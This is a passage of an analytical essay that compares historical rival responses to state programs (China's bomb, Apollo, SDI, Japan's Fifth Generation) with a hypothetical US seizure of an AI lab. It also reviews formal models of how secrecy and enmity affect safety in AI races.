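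Soviet help affected when China started its nuclear weapons program. Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, while he was fighting for control of the Soviet leadership and needed Mao's support. Mao surprised him by asking for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied that China had Soviet protection and should spend its money on the economy, then offered a small research reactor but no help with weapons. Later that month Mao told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that China had "just started scientific research" on the bomb. Mao was already counting on Soviet aid when he spoke at the January 1955 meeting, before the Soviet Union publicly offered it.

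Prestige was also a motive. In June 1958 Mao told military leaders that people say "you count for nothing" without the bomb, and promised that China would make some. *The day China entered nuclear age* (2014) quotes one professor who attributes the 1964 test mainly to Mao's anger at the break with Moscow, and partly to his wish for global status. The break cannot explain the 1955 decision, which China made when the alliance was close, but it may help explain why China continued the program. Status and security are hard to separate because Mao complained that stronger countries could bully a China that lacked the bomb.

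Mao probably wanted a bomb well before 1955. The confrontation over Taiwan made it urgent, and uranium and Soviet aid made it look possible.

### Soviet aid and its withdrawal

Soviet engineers built China a research reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) at a site outside Beijing. Chinese physicists trained at a new joint institute in Dubna, near Moscow. A former head of the Institute of Physics recalled that its nuclear staff grew from about 60 to 6,000 between May 1957 and November 1959. The Soviet government intended this help for peaceful uses, but Mao planned from the start to use it for weapons.

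On October 15, 1957, Moscow agreed to help China directly with weapons, promising a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, uranium enrichment equipment, and sample missiles. Khrushchev's rivals had tried to remove him that June, and Shen and Xia argue that he offered the help in return for Mao's support. They reject an older view that he acted out of a romantic faith in world revolution. Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* dates his decision to the spring of 1957, before his rivals' attempt. If that date is right, Mao's support in June was not the reason, though Khrushchev may have been grateful for Chinese support during the Polish and Hungarian crises of 1956.

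Even at its most generous, Soviet aid had limits. Weapons specialists could lecture only on a 1951 bomb design, and each only on the part he had worked on.

Relations between China and the Soviet Union worsened in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen again without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. During the fighting, a Taiwanese aircraft fired an American Sidewinder missile that landed in China without exploding. When the Soviet military asked for it, Chinese officials stalled for months and then handed it over without its guidance sensor. The bomb model sat under guard in sealed railcars for about half a year while Soviet officials waited for an order to send it to China.

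The order to send the model bomb never came. In a letter of June 20, 1959, the Soviet leadership told Beijing that sending it could wreck the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban, and put off a decision for about two years. By August 23, 1960, every Soviet specialist in China's nuclear industry had gone home. Of the 30 nuclear projects Moscow had promised to help with, nine were complete that September, and nine others shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

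Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the refusal a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the program and deprived Moscow of its leverage. In July 1960, Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of weapons science, wrote to Mao that indignation was useless and that the pressure might spur China to become self-reliant. He also urged more scientific intelligence work against capitalist countries. That month, Mao told colleagues that if Khrushchev had handed over the technology, the debt would have been hard to repay.

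Historians disagree about how much China owed to Soviet aid. Publishers Weekly's review of *China Builds the Bomb*, the 1988 history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, says the Soviets played a critical role early on but the Chinese did most of the work without foreign help. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that Soviet aid hindered China in the long run. Shen and Xia, who had access to archives released later, conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. They also reject Lewis and Xue's view that Moscow promised full-scale help because it needed Chinese uranium. Chinese foreign ministry files show that the Soviet government proposed changing the joint uranium agreement in July 1956, after which China ran the mines itself.

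These judgments can be reconciled, because Soviet engineers gave China the outline of a whole industry, from mining to bomb design, but the Chinese had to finish the hardest parts alone. The officials who wrote the earliest detailed Chinese accounts also had reasons to stress self-reliance. EBSCO's *China Explodes Its First Nuclear Bomb* notes that little was public until the 1980s, when Nie's memoirs and an official history by the nuclear ministry appeared.

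### How the program got first call on resources

China started recruiting on a large scale within 15 months of the decision. On April 23, 1956, the party's Central Committee ordered the transfer of 1,895 officials and technical staff and 5,055 workers into atomic work, and set aside 3,222 new graduates for it. These 10,172 people were assigned when, according to the Central Committee, many other fields were short of staff. The entire Soviet atomic project had employed about a thousand people in early 1945.

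Two days later Mao argued that the way to get a bomb was to spend less on the army. He wanted to cut the military's share of the state budget from 30 percent to about 20 percent and put the savings into factories, since only a stronger economy could support such a program. He suggested that officers who said they wanted the bomb but would not accept the cut did not really want it.

Scientists had less choice. Zhou complained in January 1955 that leading physicists were serving as deans and administrators, and said the government had to "liberate" them. Beijing had long tried and failed to transfer one of them, a deputy dean at Zhejiang University, so Zhou said the government would now order him to move. The Academy of Sciences also got first pick of students returning from abroad.

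The Second Ministry of Machine Building, whose name was deliberately dull, ran the nuclear industry. According to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, guidelines from July 1958 ranked nuclear weapons above other national projects. After the Soviet refusal, Zhou told the ministry to drop its less urgent work and plan on eight years to develop a bomb. The project was code-named 596 so that nobody would forget the date of the refusal, June 1959.

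By then, Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize and collectivize rapidly, had set off a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In the spring of 1960, grain ran short in the biggest cities and especially in the nuclear test areas. The China scholars Teiwes and Sun write that Zhou asked the party leader of Anhui province to send grain, although the famine had hit Anhui severely.

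In the summer of 1961 the leadership argued over whether to suspend the advanced weapons programs. Opponents wanted the money for the economy and for conventional arms. Nie argued for continuing, and the foreign minister, Chen Yi, is famous for saying that China should build the bomb even if it had to pawn its trousers. Nie's side won. An order of July 16, 1961, translated by Shen and Xia's publisher, shows how the Central Committee protected the ministry:

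- Other organizations had to hand over 178 senior specialists and managers, most or all of them by October.
- Selected factories had to fill the ministry's orders first and deal with it directly.
- The Coal Ministry gave up an experienced mining team, and the Health Ministry assigned a Beijing hospital to treat nuclear workers.
- Everything the ministry shipped traveled as military freight.

These transfers were small for a country of China's size, but they probably mattered more than one would expect from their number. One missing instrument or specialist could delay a plant, and in a planned economy the ministry could not simply buy what it lacked.

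In November 1962 the party put a special commission above all the ministries. Zhou chaired it, and its other members were seven vice premiers and seven ministers. The people who controlled the competing budgets and factories therefore had to settle their disputes in front of him. In September 1964 the commission asked Mao to choose whether to test that autumn, test the following spring or delay for strategic reasons. American officials had considered attacking the program before it was ready to test. China exploded its first bomb on October 16, five years and four months after the Soviet refusal.

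The rest of the program moved faster. In October 1966 China fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead, which detonated over a test range. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, counts a test on December 28, 1966 as the country's first hydrogen bomb, two years and two months after its first atomic bomb. None of the other four early nuclear powers made that step so quickly, and the United States took seven years.

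Monetary estimates of the cost are rough and would leave out the grain from Anhui. *The day China entered nuclear age* gives a figure of about 2.8 billion yuan, roughly double what the Korean War cost China, citing a magazine published by a state-owned missile maker. In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, Barnett (1966), an American army engineer, estimated the first device's cost in dollars from the capital and operating costs of the facilities. The CIA's *Costing Nuclear Programs* explains that this method misleads because the price at which American technicians could reproduce a foreign plant reveals little about the labor and materials foreigners needed to build it in their own economy.

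### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen (also spelled Tsien Hsue-shen), who led China's missile research, had spent 20 years in the United States, and American security officials had helped to drive him out. He came to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a scholarship in 1935 and earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology. The Los Angeles Times' *One year ago* (2010) credits him with contributing to jet-assisted takeoff for aircraft.

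In 1950 the American government accused Qian Xuesen of Communist sympathies and took away his security clearance. According to Qi's *Qian Xuesen*, officials detained him near Los Angeles for more than ten days. He then spent five years under a deportation order and restrictions that kept him from leaving.

A prisoner exchange ended the standoff. In August 1955 American and Chinese diplomats opened talks in Geneva, and China announced it would free 11 American airmen, as Time's *The Nation Eyes East* reported. The travel ban on Qian ended on August 4, according to Caltech. State Department papers declassified decades later revealed a secret swap, according to Seton Hall University's account. Qian sailed in September. Dan Kimball, a Navy official who had tried for years to keep him, called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did."

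The evidence that Qian was a spy is poor. Immigration officials investigated him for five years and found no documentary proof of Communist involvement. A congressional report in 1999 still called him a spy, but his supporters replied that the report lacked evidence, according to Macmillan's *Qian Xuesen*. A 1998 Defense Intelligence Agency briefing said he had worked on the Titan missile and taken its technology to China. *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* (Aftergood, 2008) notes that the first Titan contract was dated October 1955, after Qian had left.

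China made Qian director of its new missile academy in October 1956. Day writes in *A dragon in winter* that Qian first had to teach students the basics of aeronautical engineering, and that much of his later role remains unclear. Soviet specialists also contributed, bringing R-2 missiles, an improved version of the German V-2. By July 1958, they and their first Chinese trainees had taught 1,357 soldiers to use the missiles. Qian told the soldiers that the R-2 was outdated but would save them from taking detours. China might have had missiles without him, though probably later, since it had almost nobody else who could direct such work.

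A government that seized an AI lab would face a similar choice. It would probably require security clearances, which many researchers born in China could not get, and some of them would go home. They could take with them the practical judgment that jhallard thinks a government would struggle to seize. Keeping them in the country against their will, as the United States did with Qian, might make them more willing to help a rival later.

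### A threat as distinct from a program

The United States had nuclear weapons throughout the first five years of Communist rule in China, and Mao knew roughly what they could do. But he approved a Chinese weapons program only during a confrontation in which the United States might have used them against China. This suggests, as the Soviet case does, that Beijing would react less to a seizure itself than to what Washington did with the lab afterwards. The closest parallel to 1954 would be American officials hinting, during a Taiwan crisis, at what the lab's models could do to Chinese networks.

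The 1955 decision is weaker evidence that China would ignore a program that came without threats. Mao said that year that his government had been busy with other things, and China, poor and just out of a civil war and the Korean War, could not have built a bomb much sooner, however threatened it felt. China now has its own AI companies and researchers, so it could respond to a seizure without first spending years building that capacity.

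China's response in the 1960s was also smaller than the American program that prompted it. Mao saw little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures," as China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) quotes him, and settled for a small arsenal. That was sensible for a poor country because even a few surviving nuclear weapons could make a stronger enemy hesitate. Chinese leaders could respond to a lab seizure in the same limited way only if they thought a weaker AI could protect them from a stronger one.

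## State programs that rivals matched late, in part or not at all

Rivals do not always match a major state program. The Soviet Union and China both went on to build nuclear weapons, but people tend to cite those cases because the rival did match the program. In other cases the response was slower, smaller or different in kind. The Soviet leadership took more than three years to commit to a race to the Moon. In 1985 it approved research to match President Reagan's missile defense program, then turned to cheaper countermeasures two years later. Western governments responded quickly to a Japanese artificial intelligence program, but with research budgets of ordinary size.

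### The Soviet response to Apollo

On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy announced that the United States would try to put a man on the Moon by the end of the 1960s. According to Day and Siddiqi in *Moon in the Crosshairs*, he wanted to dispel an impression of American weakness after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in orbit that April. He picked a goal distant enough for the United States to get there first. He was not responding to a Soviet lunar program, since the CIA had told him it did not know whether the Soviet Union was heading for the Moon.

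Soviet leaders knew the goal and deadline of the American Moon program from Kennedy's speech, but they did not take them seriously. Siddiqi (2000), in *Challenge to Apollo*, sees disbelief as the only possible explanation for their indifference between 1961 and 1963. The Soviet Union was still achieving space firsts, and NASA's record gave little reason to expect a landing within the decade. Khrushchev and his colleagues also cared more about catching up with American missiles. Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet spacecraft designer, was developing a giant rocket, the N1, but intended it mainly for military payloads and flights to Mars.

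American test flights began to change Soviet minds. By April 1963 NASA had flown the Saturn I, a forerunner of its Moon rocket, four times without a failure. That month Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, held a meeting to discuss a response to the speech Kennedy had given almost two years earlier. In June Korolev showed Khrushchev drawings of the N1 and a lunar ship, and estimated that a landing would cost 10 to 12 billion rubles. Khrushchev promised only to think about it. Soviet farming was in crisis, and the government had to import grain.

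Khrushchev was also tempted to share the cost with the Americans. Kennedy proposed a joint expedition in September 1963, and Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled that his father was ready to defend the proposal to the Soviet military, which feared for its secrets. Kennedy's assassination that November ended the idea. According to Sergei, the chief designers eventually won his father's support for a Soviet landing by telling him it would cost much less than the American program.

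Siddiqi's book dates Khrushchev's spoken approval to March 1964, but a later article based on newly declassified documents, *A secret uncovered* (Siddiqi, 2004), moves it to July 17. NASA put a dummy Apollo spacecraft into orbit on May 28, and Air & Space's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* describes that launch as the event that alarmed Soviet managers most. The launch could have influenced Khrushchev's approval only if the July date is right. Korolev was already alarmed three days before the launch, when he drafted a letter to Leonid Brezhnev, who oversaw the space program, warning that the Americans might land on the moon in 1967. He also complained that the Defense Ministry had cut the year's money for building the N1's launch site from 11 million rubles to 4 million.

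The Soviet government finally committed to a Moon landing on August 3, 1964, with a target date of 1967 or 1968. The decree budgeted 1.23 billion rubles for lunar programs through 1970, including 700 million for the landing. Korolev's 1963 estimate was at least 14 times the landing budget, though it may have covered a longer period. By January 1973 the landing program had cost 2.4 billion rubles. Siddiqi puts that at about $7.2 billion, using a very rough rate of three dollars to the ruble. Apollo cost about $25 billion.

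The Soviet effort was also divided. The decree gave the landing to Korolev but assigned a flight around the Moon to a competing designer, Vladimir Chelomey, even though the government had approved Korolev's plan for such a flight less than two years earlier. In February 1967 a new decree made both missions objectives of national importance. Within two weeks the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, refused to pay for a service to recover cosmonauts returning from the Moon. "I am against Moon missions," he said, according to Siddiqi's book, which NASA published. The N1 failed on all four launches, and the government canceled it in 1974, five years after the American landing.

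Outsiders misread the Soviet response at the time. In July 1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell, just back from a tour of Soviet facilities, wrote to NASA that Keldysh had told him the Soviet Union had rejected a crewed landing for the time being. Americans began to ask whether they were racing alone. Four days after Lovell wrote, Korolev sent Soviet officials a proposal that made a landing the N1's first goal. In November 1966 *Aviation Week & Space Technology* reported that Moscow seemed to have conceded the race. Less than three months later, a Soviet decree raised the landing's priority. If Washington saw no Chinese program in the first years after a seizure, it could likewise wrongly conclude that China was not competing.

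### The Soviet response to Star Wars

On March 23, 1983, President Reagan announced a plan to develop defenses that could destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and critics called it Star Wars. A working missile shield would have threatened the Soviet Union more than an American Moon landing did, and Soviet leaders immediately accused Washington of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike.

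Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry to the party's Central Committee. At first neither the leaders nor the military grasped the scale of the American program, which became clearer only when Washington formally set it up in 1984. The authorities asked experts to assess the technology, and a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers also had reason to doubt the technology, because they had spent much of the 1970s on lasers for missile defense and gave up in 1978, when the lasers could not destroy a warhead.

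The defense industry pressed for a matching program anyway. On July 15, 1985, the government approved two large packages of research and development. D-20 covered ground-based missile defenses, and SK-1000 covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The government wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case a full defense system became necessary, but it did not commit to deploying anything.

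Much of the work in the packages had begun in the 1970s, although together they looked like a huge effort to match SDI. SK-1000 included almost every Soviet space launcher and satellite program, even the Mir space station. Podvig thinks the industry probably bundled them together to get more reliable funding. The experts' skeptical reports may even have helped, because they also recommended continuing research on beam weapons.

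The space-based laser project Skif shows how the leadership's priorities changed. Engineers had worked on it since 1976 without producing any hardware. The July 1985 decisions called for a mock-up to fly as early as 1986. By the time it was ready, Mikhail Gorbachev's government was negotiating arms reductions and did not want to be seen testing weapons in space, so officials canceled the weapon-related experiments. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

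The leadership also had the cheaper option of countering SDI. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days after the summit, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American missile shield. The resulting plans went to the Defense Council in July 1987, and the government approved them soon afterwards. Engineers could shorten the time a missile's engines burned, spin the missile so that a laser heated it less, add decoys, or attack the American satellites. Soviet officials estimated that their main package of antisatellite work would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000.

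Podvig gives no total for Soviet spending because he considers Soviet military cost figures very unreliable. He judges the burden by what the industry built, and most of the projects never got past paper research. Even the missile improvements were contingency plans, to be used only if arms talks failed or the United States left the treaty limiting missile defenses. A few projects survived, including a gliding warhead designed to evade defenses, which Soviet engineers tested in 1990 and Russia tested again in 2004 as an answer to a later American missile defense plan.

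Some Americans believe SDI helped defeat the Soviet Union by confronting it with a technological race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always took the milder view that the program played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig's documents are strong evidence against the claim that the cost of matching SDI exhausted the Soviet economy. They are weaker evidence about whether SDI made Soviet leaders lose confidence in their own system, because leaders might not have written such doubts down.

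### Western responses to Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a computer that would run many operations at once and draw conclusions by logical reasoning, which the project's planners expected to be the basis of AI. They called it the Fifth Generation because they counted four earlier generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes to dense microchips. The project is the closest historical parallel to a state program for AGI, though Japan was an American ally and the rivalry was mainly commercial.

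Japan presented its plans at an international conference in 1981, and several governments sent delegations. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, from the project's own archive, says they mainly concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organizing industrial research and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. Japan's earlier successes made this easy to believe. In an American assessment from the time, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) later put online, the writer cited experience in other industries as a reason to worry and reported near-unanimous agreement that the United States had to keep its technical lead in computing for national security.

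The responses came within about two years:

| Program | Began | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1982 | $400 million over ten years |
| US Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years |
| Britain's Alvey program | 1983 | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government |
| Europe's ESPRIT program, first phase | 1984 | 1.5 billion European currency units over five years, half of it public money |

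The American program alone cost two and a half times as much as the Japanese project it was partly meant to answer. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the American program and aimed it at military uses such as a driverless vehicle and an AI assistant for fighter pilots. American computer companies also pooled some of their research in a consortium called MCC.

None of these was a crash program. A billion dollars over ten years was small by the Pentagon's standards, and the Europeans mostly copied Japan's way of organizing research instead of its plan for a reasoning machine. Alvey and ESPRIT paid companies and universities to work together on problems that were still some way from the market. European companies and universities had rarely worked together across borders, so people who wanted more cooperation already had a case, and Japan's plans gave them an occasion to make it. The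 American writer remarked that "the Japanese may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress.

The Japanese project fell well short of both the hopes and the fears about it. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the project had turned away from advancing AI, although computer scientists at an American national laboratory were still impressed by its machines. In June 1992, as the project ended, a newspaper story reprinted by San José State University reported that it had missed many of its goals and that Japan's computer industry did not want the technology. The Japanese government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Western governments had responded to Japan's stated plans and committed most of their money before anyone could tell whether those plans would work.

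### Four things that affected the response

Four factors help to explain why rivals responded differently: whether the rival thought the goal would be decisive, whether it thought the goal was feasible, whether it had a cheaper way to protect itself than matching the program, and whether some of its own agencies might gain money or influence by warning of the threat.

| Case | Decisive? | Feasible? | Cheaper counter? | Did agencies gain from alarm? | Response |
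|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | No, mainly a matter of prestige | Doubted until 1963 or 1964 | For a time, through easier space firsts | Korolev did, but the military resisted | A late, underfunded program |
| SDI | Yes, if it worked | Mostly doubted | Yes | Yes, the defense industry | Matching research, then countermeasures |
| Fifth Generation | Yes, for the computer industry | Widely believed | None that was obvious | Yes, research agencies and companies | Quick programs of moderate size |
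| Seized AI lab | Disputed | Partly demonstrated | Disputed | Probably | Uncertain |

Three cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, since even yes-or-no answers would allow 16 combinations. The two nuclear programs fit the general pattern because leaders in both countries came to see the bomb as decisive and proven, and had no cheaper substitute they trusted.

A simple calculation shows how the first three factors interact. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the program works, and *L* the loss it would suffer if the program worked and it had no answer. The expected cost of doing nothing is *pL*. Matching the program costs *M* and is assumed, for simplicity, to remove the whole loss. A cheaper counter costs *K* but removes only a share *r* of the loss, so its expected cost is *K* + (1 − *r*)*pL*. The numbers below are invented and reproduce the historical choices,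 so they illustrate the reasoning but don't test it.

| Case | *p* | *L* | Doing nothing | Matching | Cheaper counter | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo in 1961 | 20% | 20 | 4 | 15 | None | Do nothing |
| Apollo in 1964 | 80% | 20 | 16 | 15 | None | Match |
| SDI | 10% | 200 | 20 | 15 | 4 | Counter |
| Fifth Generation | 50% | 20 | 10 | 3 | None | Match |
| Seized lab, strong counter | 30% | 200 | 60 | 40 | 11 | Counter |
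| Seized lab, weak counter | 30% | 200 | 60 | 40 | 47 | Match |

Without a cheaper counter, the Soviet Union would have had reason to match SDI even if SDI had a 10 percent chance of working, because the possible loss was so large. For the seized lab, the counter costs 5 and removes 90 percent of the loss in the first version but 30 percent in the second. China would prefer the counter to matching if it removed more than about 42 percent of the loss.

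Domestic agencies can affect whether a state matches a rival's program by changing what leaders believe about the other numbers. The Soviet defense industry had reason to exaggerate the danger from SDI, and Korolev and his colleagues had reason to understate the cost of a Moon landing. In this example, if Khrushchev had expected matching Apollo to cost 30, he would have done better not to try.

### Where a seized AI lab would fit

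Experts disagree most about whether AGI would be decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of even months could be decisive, while Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state could protect its ability to retaliate. Di Dongsheng thinks a seizure would be closer to Apollo, an expensive project that China could safely ignore. China's response would depend on which of these views its leaders accept, which their public statements don't make clear.

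The feasibility of powerful AI is less disputed, because the lab would already have working models. Chinese leaders would be more like Soviet managers after the Saturn flights than on the day of Kennedy's speech. But the government would be seizing the lab for its next models, and nobody could be sure how capable those would be. Foreign experts misjudged where the Fifth Generation project would lead, even though its backers had real computers and a detailed plan.

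China could respond more cheaply by stealing the lab's models, sabotaging its data centers or relying on its nuclear weapons. It could also wait for the Americans to show what works and then copy it. Someone who regards AGI as a general technology that spreads through the economy, like electricity, may think that following closely is good enough, but anyone who expects the first AGI to help build its successors will think a follower could fall further behind each month. The comparison with SDI is imperfect because a few warheads getting through would have defeated the purpose of a missile shield, while no single countermeasure would cancel an AI lead that helped with weapons, spying and research at once.

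Some people in China would almost certainly benefit from alarm over a seizure. The Ministry of State Security has already published a long list of AI dangers from abroad, and Chinese labs would welcome more chips and money. Whether the labs got them would depend on the people who control competing budgets. Korolev spent more than a year pressing for a lunar program that the Soviet military did not want to pay for. China's armed forces might likewise prefer to spend the money on missiles and ships.

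If Chinese agencies moved first, the early response to a seizure could look much like the Soviet packages of July 1985. Ministries and companies could present work they had already planned as an answer to the United States, and American officials could mistake the combined spending for a crash program. They would learn more from how much of the money was new and whether Beijing had moved chips or researchers to the work from other projects.

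## What formal race models say about knowing a rival's capabilities

If the American government seized a lab and classified its work, Beijing would know less about the lab's progress and precautions, but it would learn that Washington cared enough about AI to take the lab over. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of technology races that bear on both effects. Most are about how much safety competitors give up for speed, and assume that both sides are already racing. They can therefore help show how dangerous a race would become if China were in one, but not whether a seizure would bring China into a race.

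### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

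A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, the share of the prize's value that a team loses when another team wins. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as:

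(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower's expected payoff is 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If a seizure raises enmity to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would bring safety back to 0.4.

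### What a seizure would do to the leader's safety

Because safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, a seizure that merged the American labs would make the race safer only if it increased the lead proportionally more than enmity. Forethought's argument that a bigger lead reduces the need to race leaves out enmity.

By jhallard's estimate, a six-month halt would also cut the American lead from seven months to one. If a lead of 0.2 stands for seven months, one month is about 0.03. With enmity still at 0.5, American safety in the race after the halt would be about 0.06 instead of 0.4. The model leaves out what researchers might learn about safety during the halt, which would be the main reason to halt.

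The formula also implies that a careful leader is easier to overtake. Suppose Washington seized a lab and imposed a safety level of 0.6, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. China's expected payoff would be 0.3 from staying behind and nearly 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. Washington could keep safety at 0.6 only if its lead grew to 0.3 or enmity fell to one third. Convincing Beijing that the seizure was for safety might therefore encourage China to speed up, unless Beijing also became less opposed to an American victory.

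### Secrecy and ignorance

Armstrong and colleagues compare this public case with two others. In both, a team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on cutting corners.

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. With two teams, safety is *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to 1. A strong team can take precautions because it expects to win anyway, while a weak team takes more risks.

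In the no-information case, teams do not know their own capability. The paper compares this to AI researchers who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If one of two such teams cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(2*e*).

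Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The paper concludes that more information increases the danger, but its formulas fully support this only for the no-information case, which is never more dangerous than the others. When enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters a lot, as in the top row, teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than teams that keep them secret. A seizure could not create the no-information case, since a government that took over a lab would know what its models could do. Washington would be choosing between secrecy and openness, and neither is generally safer in the model.

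Secrecy makes the leader more careful when the race is close and less careful when the rival is far behind. For example, a leader with a capability of 0.8 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.4 if it does not know how strong its rival is. If it does know, it sets its safety level equal to its lead, which is 0.1 against a rival at 0.7 and 0.7 against a rival at 0.1.

Merging teams usually lowers the chance of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that an industry shifts resources toward speed when it splits into more companies. In the Armstrong model with public information, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, going from five teams to two reduces the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent. But if the merger also raises enmity to 1, the chance stays at 67 percent. The model probably overstates the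 benefit of merging American labs, because it assumes that all teams are equally hostile to each other, while American labs presumably mind losing to each other less than losing to China.

### When openness is safer

In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states again trade safety for performance, but a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability:

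1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

Decisiveness, *m*, measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if it is 6 and 98 percent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of the Armstrong model.

Luck makes both states more careful because cutting corners no longer gains them much. It also affects whether public or private information is more dangerous. In the main simulation, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. In a highly decisive race, states that know they are close can gain a lot from a small cut in safety. When luck plays a larger part, that gain shrinks quickly and both states add precautions. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from states that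 suspect they are behind, and their behavior changes more slowly.

The case for secrecy is not strong even in a very decisive race. With the same values of μ and enmity, the chance of disaster under the Armstrong formulas is about 49 percent whether information is private or public. Openness is clearly worse in such a race only when μ is larger.

AI research may be fairly indecisive if, as jhallard thinks, it depends heavily on luck and judgment. In that case, classifying a seized lab's progress would tend to make a race more dangerous. If computing power mostly determines who wins, AI research would be more decisive, and secrecy might make the race safer.

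China would act on its own estimate of how decisive the AI race is, and a seizure could change that estimate. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, but leave for future work, that a state might cut corners because it believes its rival considers the race decisive, even if the state itself does not. Chinese officials who saw Washington give one lab most of the country's AI chips could reasonably conclude that American officials expected the chips to decide the race.

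A seizure could also raise enmity, which in the model can be high either because two states dislike each other or because losing would do great harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even bitter rivals would take few risks to be first with a slightly better tank. If Beijing already assumes that Washington is hostile, a seizure would raise enmity mainly by suggesting that AGI is near and decisive.

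The race is even more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing its own unsafe system before the winner finishes. Each state then has less of the responsibility for overall safety and invests less in it. This assumption fits two countries training powerful models at the same time better than Armstrong's assumption that only the winner's precautions count.

### Hidden progress in newer models

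Models published in 2026 let competitors watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, *g*, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

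The outcome depends on where that risk falls relative to two thresholds, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain permanent restraint, because each would do better by racing. Above 1, restraint can last but all-out racing cannot. In between, either can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

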